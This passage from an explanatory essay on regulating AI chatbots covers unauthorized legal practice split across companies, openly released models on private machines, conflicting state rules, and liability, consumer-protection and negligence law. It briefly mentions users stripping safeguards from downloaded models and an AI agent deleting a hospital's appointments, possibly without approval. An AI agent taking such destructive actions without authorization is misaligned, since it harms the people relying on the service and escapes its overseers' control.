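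If one company ran all four tools, a judge could treat them as a single service, much as the Texas court looked at Quicken Family Lawyer as a whole. Separate companies are harder to hold responsible, because each can truthfully say it never advised the tenant. If a fifth company's agent chose the tools and told her what the results meant, that company would be the natural defendant. But if she combined the tools herself, she was only preparing her own case.

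Dividing a task among companies works less well when the task ends in an act reserved for license holders. Four companies can share the work of choosing an antibiotic, but a pharmacist will still want a prescription from someone authorized to write one.

### Models that nobody operates

Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on their own computer. A court can order OpenAI to change ChatGPT for every user, but it can't recall copies of a model already on thousands of private machines. The model's developer doesn't see the conversations on those machines, and users can often remove the safeguards that came with the model.

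The rules still apply to someone who uses a downloaded model to serve others. A man who sells divorce papers written by one is practising law as much as if he had used a commercial chatbot, although the state has to find him before it can enforce the rules. The rules don't cover a tenant who asks a model on her own laptop about her own lease, and there seems to be little reason for the state to stop her. The more serious gap is that children or people in a mental health crisis may use a downloaded companion chatbot that no company monitors.

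### One service and fifty sets of rules

A national chatbot company faces state rules that can conflict. Telling a tenant that her notice is invalid may be unauthorised practice in Georgia, while in Alaska an unlicensed person may say so if he doesn't claim to be an attorney. The company can adopt Georgia's rule everywhere, but then Georgia effectively decides what the chatbot may tell Alaskans. Or it can vary its answers by users' location, but users can disguise where they are or ask about another state's law.

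Large companies can pay lawyers to track the differences between states' rules. A small company may instead keep its product from answering legal questions, even in states that would have allowed it. Financial advice largely avoids this problem because a qualifying online adviser can register once with the SEC. State variation has some value, though, since Utah could try AI prescription renewals without waiting for other states to agree.

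### Could other laws do the job?

Product liability makes companies pay for injuries that a defective product causes, whatever profession the work resembles. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway allowed claims over defects in the Character.AI app to proceed on that basis. This law could cover both a therapy chatbot and a badly designed agent. But it usually compensates for physical injury or damaged property, so a user who lost only money through bad investment advice might recover nothing. The injured person must also prove that a defect caused the harm, which is difficult when the same model gives different answers to the same question.

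Consumer-protection law covers deception in any field, and state attorneys general can act before an individual could prove a loss. It led DoNotPay to change its advertising without a ruling on the practice of law. It is much less useful against a company that describes its chatbot honestly but whose chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Negligence law fills part of that gap by making companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It can adapt to new products and to tasks that no legislature foresaw. But nobody knows in advance what a court will consider reasonable for an AI agent. A private right to sue, like the one the New York Senate removed from S7263, would leave juries to decide that case by case. The opinion piece that CLEAR summarised proposes that lawmakers specify some of the duties, such as checking for conflicts of interest.

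These laws mostly act after someone has been hurt, whereas a licensing board can stop an impostor before they see any patients. The laws do cover the hospital's deleted appointments, which licensing doesn't. The hospital would still need the agent's logs to show what the agent did and whether anyone had approved the deletion.
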